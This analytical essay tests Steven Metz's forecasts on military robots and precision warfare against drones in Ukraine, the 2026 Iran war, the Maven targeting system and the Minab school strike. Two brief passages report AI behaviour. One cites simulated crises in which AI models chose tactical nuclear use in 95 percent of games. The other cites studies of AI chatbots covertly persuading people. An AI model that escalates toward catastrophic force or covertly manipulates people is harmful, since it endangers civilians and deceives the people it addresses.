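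Almost none of this exists as a working weapon. Pocket-sized scout helicopters have been in service since the early 2010s, and in 2025 a German start-up was fitting cockroaches with cameras. But the drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine are roughly the size of a dinner tray or larger. They have to carry a battery and enough explosive to do damage, and neither would fit in a robot the size of a grain of sand. The United States used missiles from a large drone to kill the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

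The hope that precise weapons would spare civilians has fared worse, since they do so only if the people using them want to. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson, and concluded that the killings were crimes against humanity.

### Who approves the shot?

Metz knew that robots would cause the most argument when they changed "from being lifters to killers", and called the idea of a killing system without direct human control "frightening". In the companion article he mostly asks questions:

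- How much autonomy should a robot have to attack targets?
- Is prior programming enough, or must a human approve each shot?
- How could the United States fight beside allies who have no robots, when its own force would probably suffer far fewer casualties?
- Should it try to stop the technology spreading, and can it, if private firms do most of the development?
- Should a force made up entirely of robots be the final goal?

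Suppose a Ukrainian operator is flying an attack drone, sees an armoured vehicle and marks it on the screen. Russian jamming cuts the radio link when the drone is a few hundred metres from the vehicle. An ordinary radio-controlled drone would probably miss, but this one has software that keeps the marked vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers the drone into it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the UN's similar definition, under which the system must identify, select and attack its target. This drone is not yet an autonomous weapon, because a human selected its target. A human also approved the shot, but nobody can now withdraw that approval. If the crew climb out with their hands up, the operator will not see them and could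 not stop the drone.

Suppose the vehicle then disappears behind some trees. If the designers let the software find and attack another vehicle instead, the drone has become an autonomous weapon, because the software has chosen a target that no person picked. The same is true if the operator sends it over a wood to hit whatever looks like a tank. The motor, camera and warhead could be identical in every version. An ally that insisted on a human choosing each target might accept the simpler drone and refuse the other, but would have to examine the software to know which it was getting. Anyone trying to control the spread of autonomous weapons faces the same problem, and a company can turn one kind of drone into the other with a software update.

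Drones that only follow a marked target are already in use. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that can track a target through jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that year that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Wirtz calls today's drones "semi-autonomous" and expects them to become more autonomous. Jamming pushes armies toward autonomy, but they can also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine do. The cable can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact.

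When Metz asked about "prior programming" in 2000, the phrase suggested engineers writing down rules for the robot to follow. The companion article mentions artificial intelligence as an aid to copying other people's technology but does not discuss machine learning. Modern recognition software learns from large numbers of example pictures, and nobody writes down the rule by which it tells a tank from a tractor. A commander who gives approval in advance therefore has to rely on tests, and the enemy can alter the targets those tests covered. Since 2024 Russian crews have welded metal sheds over their tanks to stop drones. Software trained on earlier pictures might miss such a tank, and retraining it on pictures of the covered tanks might lead it to attack a real shed.

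### Metz's answer in 2014

Fourteen years later, in *The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming*, Metz (2014) is readier to answer his own questions and accepts that some robots will use force without specific approval. He argues that insisting on a human "in the loop" sounds good in theory but has not matched how wars are fought for a century, because mines and booby traps already make "kill" decisions by design. When robots fight robots, a person may also be too slow to decide whether to shoot. He therefore thinks there may be no single right level of autonomy, and that the level could vary with the mission, the surroundings, the enemy and political guidance.

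The comparison with mines could equally support a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 160 countries have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Metz could reply that countries abandon such bans when they feel threatened. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states all decided to leave the mine treaty because of Russia. The comparison is also imperfect because mines stay where they are put, while the "mobile minefield" of drones that Wirtz imagines would move.

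Metz's point about speed is stronger. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe how Russia stepped up its attacks in 2026 with both conventional and jet-powered drones, while Ukraine developed interceptor drones to bring them down. Metz asked whether a robot might have full autonomy to destroy other robots but not people. That still seems like one of the more sensible limits, since a mistake would usually destroy only a machine, although falling wreckage could hit someone or the target could turn out to be a crewed aircraft.

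The 2014 article is less convincing about how robots would be used. Metz expected units with many robots and few soldiers to suit counterinsurgency and peacekeeping, where they could watch a large area for years without provoking the population as foreign troops do. Robots instead became important in Ukraine, in a war of trenches and artillery. He did predict that units with no humans present might carry out very dangerous assaults, as the Ukrainians tried to do at Lyptsi ten years later. He also worried that a president who could send machines would find it easier to start a war. Ukraine's use of robots is not evidence either way, because Ukraine was invaded.

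By then a wider argument had begun over whether anyone could stop armed robots. World Politics Review's *Crossing the Rubicon* describes two camps. Robert Work, who became US deputy defense secretary in 2014, and the analyst Shawn Brimley thought private-sector advances made robotic war inevitable, so the United States had to master it before its enemies did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban modelled on those for landmines and cluster munitions. Metz's sequence begins with unarmed "helper" robots, which an earlier World Politics Review article calls the least controversial kind.

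### Rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has never banned autonomous weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. It does not require a person to approve each shot. It treats a weapon that homes in on a target its operator chose as semi-autonomous, so it would allow the jammed drone. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update, because the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

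The department is meanwhile reorganising around the technology. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal. The command would specialise in a type of machine, whereas Metz had suggested organising forces by type of conflict.

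International rules have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026, a conference of the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as Jurist reports. The convention works by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers the technology. A campaign group counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules. The conference asked an expert group to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

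Metz's doubt about controlling the spread of robots looks justified so far. China makes many of the parts in Ukrainian drones and has tightened export controls on those parts since 2023, yet Ukraine's drone output has kept rising. A treaty could still limit how armies use autonomy, because soldiers follow orders and rules of engagement even when their equipment could do more. But governments would find such a treaty much harder to verify than a ban on mines.

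## Speed, precision and stalemate

Metz thought that military planners in 2000, who wanted forces that moved faster and hit more accurately than the enemy's, defined both speed and precision too narrowly. According to Tagarev's review, *The Information Revolution and Post-Modern Warfare*, the 2000 study treats "strategic speed" as equal in importance to the battlefield speed that computers provide. Strategic speed is how fast a state as a whole can decide and act. It depends on political decisions as well as on moving troops quickly, and extra transport aircraft can't make up for the time leaders spend building a consensus.

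President Biden asked Congress for a large package of aid to Ukraine in October 2023, and Congress passed it in April 2024. That political delay lasted six months, whereas faster delivery could have saved only days or weeks.

Psychological precision means producing an intended belief or attitude in enemies and observers. Planners had mostly thought about physical precision, which means hitting a target accurately from a safe distance and doing exactly the damage intended. A strike can succeed physically and fail psychologically. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber accurately hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which intelligence officers had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, and crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings.

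Psychological precision is also harder to measure than physical precision. A satellite can photograph a crater within hours, but a change in attitude becomes apparent only later, from how people behave.

### Leaders and faked broadcasts

In the companion article, Metz explained why precision had become politically important. An eighteenth-century state could win by destroying the enemy's field army or taking a few forts, but by the twentieth century whole societies had become targets. Governments still wanted to use force in 2000, but interconnection made it hard to sustain the hatred that total war requires, so they needed a way to coerce an enemy's leaders without killing everyone around them. Metz compared industrial-age war to a "psychological hammer" and thought technology might replace it with "psychological scalpels" that act directly on decision-makers.

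One possible precision weapon was what Metz called "psychotechnology". His mildest example was altering an enemy leader's image to fake a television broadcast of the leader surrendering. Others were implants, chemicals or beams that change what people perceive. He regarded all this as science fiction for the time being, and thought the United States should avoid it unless the world became much more dangerous.

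Hackers tried the fake surrender in March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted the body badly, the Ukrainian government had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video in reply. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it. Better software can now fit the head to the body convincingly, but a leader can still reply. A fake might do more harm if the real leader were dead or unable to communicate.

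Recent research on AI persuasion gives Metz's idea more support, though only in peacetime. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) found that covert persuasion worked much less well. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks and moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Deception in war is usually covert, and enemy officers have good reason to distrust a chatbot.

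### Quick wars and another Western Front

Two of Metz's forecasts seem to contradict each other. In the companion article, he expects future wars to be "decided in days, hours, or even minutes", even if they take much longer to end, so planning campaigns in phases would make little sense. He also expects wars to span the globe, so a single worldwide commander might eventually replace the American regional ones. Yet in the same article he warns of another Somme or Verdun early in the century, with armies stuck as they were from 1915 to 1918.

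Metz reconciles speed and precision with stalemate by putting the stalemate first. Europe's generals began the First World War planning to punch a hole in the enemy's line and send cavalry through it, an idea close to blitzkrieg. Machine guns, barbed wire and heavy artillery stopped them, and their armies were too big to supply in a fast advance. The idea succeeded only when armies had motor vehicles, radios and close air support. Metz thought new technology might again break the stalemate. Scattered forces would gather briefly on an objective and then disperse, and new fuels and directed-energy weapons would make them less dependent on fixed supply bases. Until then, "the generals of 2020" might understand fast manoeuvre but be unable to carry it out.

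The war in Ukraine began later than Metz's "first decade or so" but otherwise resembles the stalemate he described. John Arquilla, who co-wrote the 1997 essay on networks with Ronfeldt, writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that Russian troops have gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916. But in September 2022, Ukraine retook much of the Kharkiv region, where Russia's lines were thin, in about a week.

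Metz was wrong about the cause of stalemate, however. He suggested that weapons of mass destruction would be mainly responsible, because an army that gathered in one place would be a perfect target and could not keep its supplies moving. Russia has not used its nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but the front froze anyway because sensors, drones, mines and precise artillery have made it deadly to mass troops or drive supplies forward. Metz described the mechanism correctly but attributed it to the wrong weapons. The same article discusses Libicki's popup warfare, in which precision weapons drive both sides into hiding, but Metz did not connect that idea with his own forecast of stalemate.

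The breakout has not happened either. Arquilla credits Ukraine's AI-guided drones with helping to hold back a much larger Russian force, so for now the new technology is strengthening the defence.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war on Iran is a better test of the forecast about quick decisions. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

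American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which is powered by Palantir's software. It combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older databases, and recommends places to strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that it also helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, though The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets. The system is meant to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from gathering intelligence to completing a strike. Vision of Humanity describes this as a long-standing American aim. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

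This is a large gain in the kind of speed planners already valued, but it did not decide the war. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. That month, the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* described something like a ceasefire that was continually being tested. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, O'Connor found that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The worldwide commander Metz described has not appeared either, since Cooper's command is regional.

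Metz allowed that a war might be decided quickly but take a long time to end. His forecast could still be right in that sense, but only if the first days of this war settled something important, and it is hard to identify what that would be.

Metz's idea of strategic speed explains the outcome better. Maven can shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, but it doesn't help a government agree on what would count as winning or persuade the other side to accept it. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". Metz's own institute had published a warning about this in 2001, in which Echevarria examined Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept that linked speed with decisiveness, and found its definition incoherent and several of its assumptions deeply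 flawed.

Iran also had some of the same advantages as its attackers. A Shanghai company, MizarVision, published AI-labeled satellite pictures of American bases and aircraft. Iran later attacked a number of the places shown, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. This fits Metz's expectation that weaker states would acquire advanced technology in a few chosen fields, though it doesn't prove that Iran used the pictures.

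### Strikes on leaders

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, which makes the war a direct test of Metz's hope that technology would let a state attack only the enemy's leaders. Khamenei's son took over and Iran went on fighting. The attackers also hit thousands of other targets, so they did not spare the population.

Two other cases support Metz more. In September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, along with many of its commanders, and Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months later. But Israel had also bombed Lebanon heavily and sent in ground troops. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single night. The military used Claude in the operation, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. The seizure was close to Metz's war between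 leaderships, although Maduro's vice-president took over and much of his government stayed in place. Removing a leader seems to work best when the successor is willing to make a deal, which greater accuracy can't guarantee.

### Did AI-aided air power fail?

In his August 2026 essay, Arquilla argues that it did, and that the fault lies in strategic bombing itself. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. They dropped more on North Vietnam than the Allies had dropped on Nazi Germany, but the United States lost that war. He accepts that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999, but says it did negligible damage to Serbia's concealed ground forces. Air Force generals told him they hoped AI would finally make bombing decisive. His April piece, *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026), makes a similar case.

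The strongest argument for AI is that it did the job its users gave it. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed. The Week quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security calling AI "incredibly valuable" for handling so much battlefield data. The attackers killed Iran's leader on the first day and, by Cooper's account, had hit most of the targets on their list by July. Without Maven, the same campaign might have taken longer and exposed American crews to more danger. On this view, the politicians who expected bombing to make Iran give in are responsible for the failure.

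The two positions are closer than they look, because Arquilla also thinks AI is useful for drones that support troops, for predicting when aircraft need repair, and for supply. The war gives good evidence that AI could not make strategic bombing succeed, and hardly any evidence that it made bombing less effective. But the number of targets is weak evidence of success, since it measures what the attackers did and gives little information about what Iran's leaders then decided.

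### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. O'Connor instead gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

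Most accounts agree that American records still listed the school as a military site. They differ on why nobody corrected the mistake before the strike:

- An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. The Decoder takes this from a *Los Angeles Times* report.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". CNN's sources said so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
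- People made the error, and AI did not. This is the view of the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason for doubt.
- Maven recommended the site, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg's sources added that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

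Palantir denies responsibility, saying there was no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, although investigators sent them to Central Command in April. An official quoted by CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, attributed the delay to failures that went back years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

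International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the case in its headline. The unreleased review reportedly blamed old intelligence and a shortage of civilian-harm staff as well as reliance on Maven. These causes are compatible. The record was wrong before the war began, and the Belgrade embassy bombing shows that people can make the same kind of mistake without AI. Maven changed how many such records officers could act on in a day. A 2025 Air Force doctrine note, quoted by Arquilla, had warned that inaccurate data can "poison" AI systems.

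The Minab strike was also a failure of psychological precision. The missiles were physically accurate if they hit the building on the target list, but they gave Iran a powerful argument that the war was illegal.

### Automation bias

The over-trust that Bloomberg's sources described is known as automation bias. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, define it as people's tendency to defer to automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. They cite research in high-stakes settings where people accepted such recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations were incorrect.

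Suppose that one in a hundred entries on a target list is wrong, and that reviewers miss 70 percent of the wrong ones. A staff that handles 100 targets a day will approve about seven wrong ones every ten days, while a staff that handles 1,000 a day with equally careful reviewers will approve about seven every day. If the faster pace also leaves less time for each check, reviewers will probably miss a larger share. The real rates for Maven are unknown, but a faster system needs a lower error rate to keep the number of mistakes the same.

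Arquilla calculates that the early pace of about 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for each. The Air Force's eventual goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds. His arithmetic assumes that staff consider one target at a time, but many teams can work in parallel and choose fixed targets months ahead. That extra time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the targets. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

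AI may still plan better than people when the information is good. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base described in *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), an AI system produced battle plans in under a minute, and assessors rated 97 percent of them workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and assessors rated 48 percent of their plans workable. But the vendor had cleaned up the data before the trial, and the problem at Minab was the data. Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and keep most of the people who coordinate it and take responsibility for it. Some of the people missing at Minab were specialists whose job was to question the target.

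Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main danger is that nobody checks the results, whoever makes the decision. Militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, he said, so they don't get them. A system built to find a thousand targets could presumably also search for signs that a building has become a school.

AI could also speed up political decisions, which is closer to what Metz meant by strategic speed. Arquilla says that American officials have used basic programs for crisis decisions since 2017. He cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran 21 simulated crises with three AI models. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. These games are weak evidence about a real crisis, where leaders could reject the advice, but automation bias could lead them to accept it.

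White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, warns that opposing algorithms could drive a crisis out of control if they act on predictions without waiting for people. He wants commanders to set limits before the fighting starts, including automatic circuit-breakers and a minimum confidence level for any action. Such a minimum might not have saved the school at Minab, because a system can assign high confidence to a record that is years out of date.
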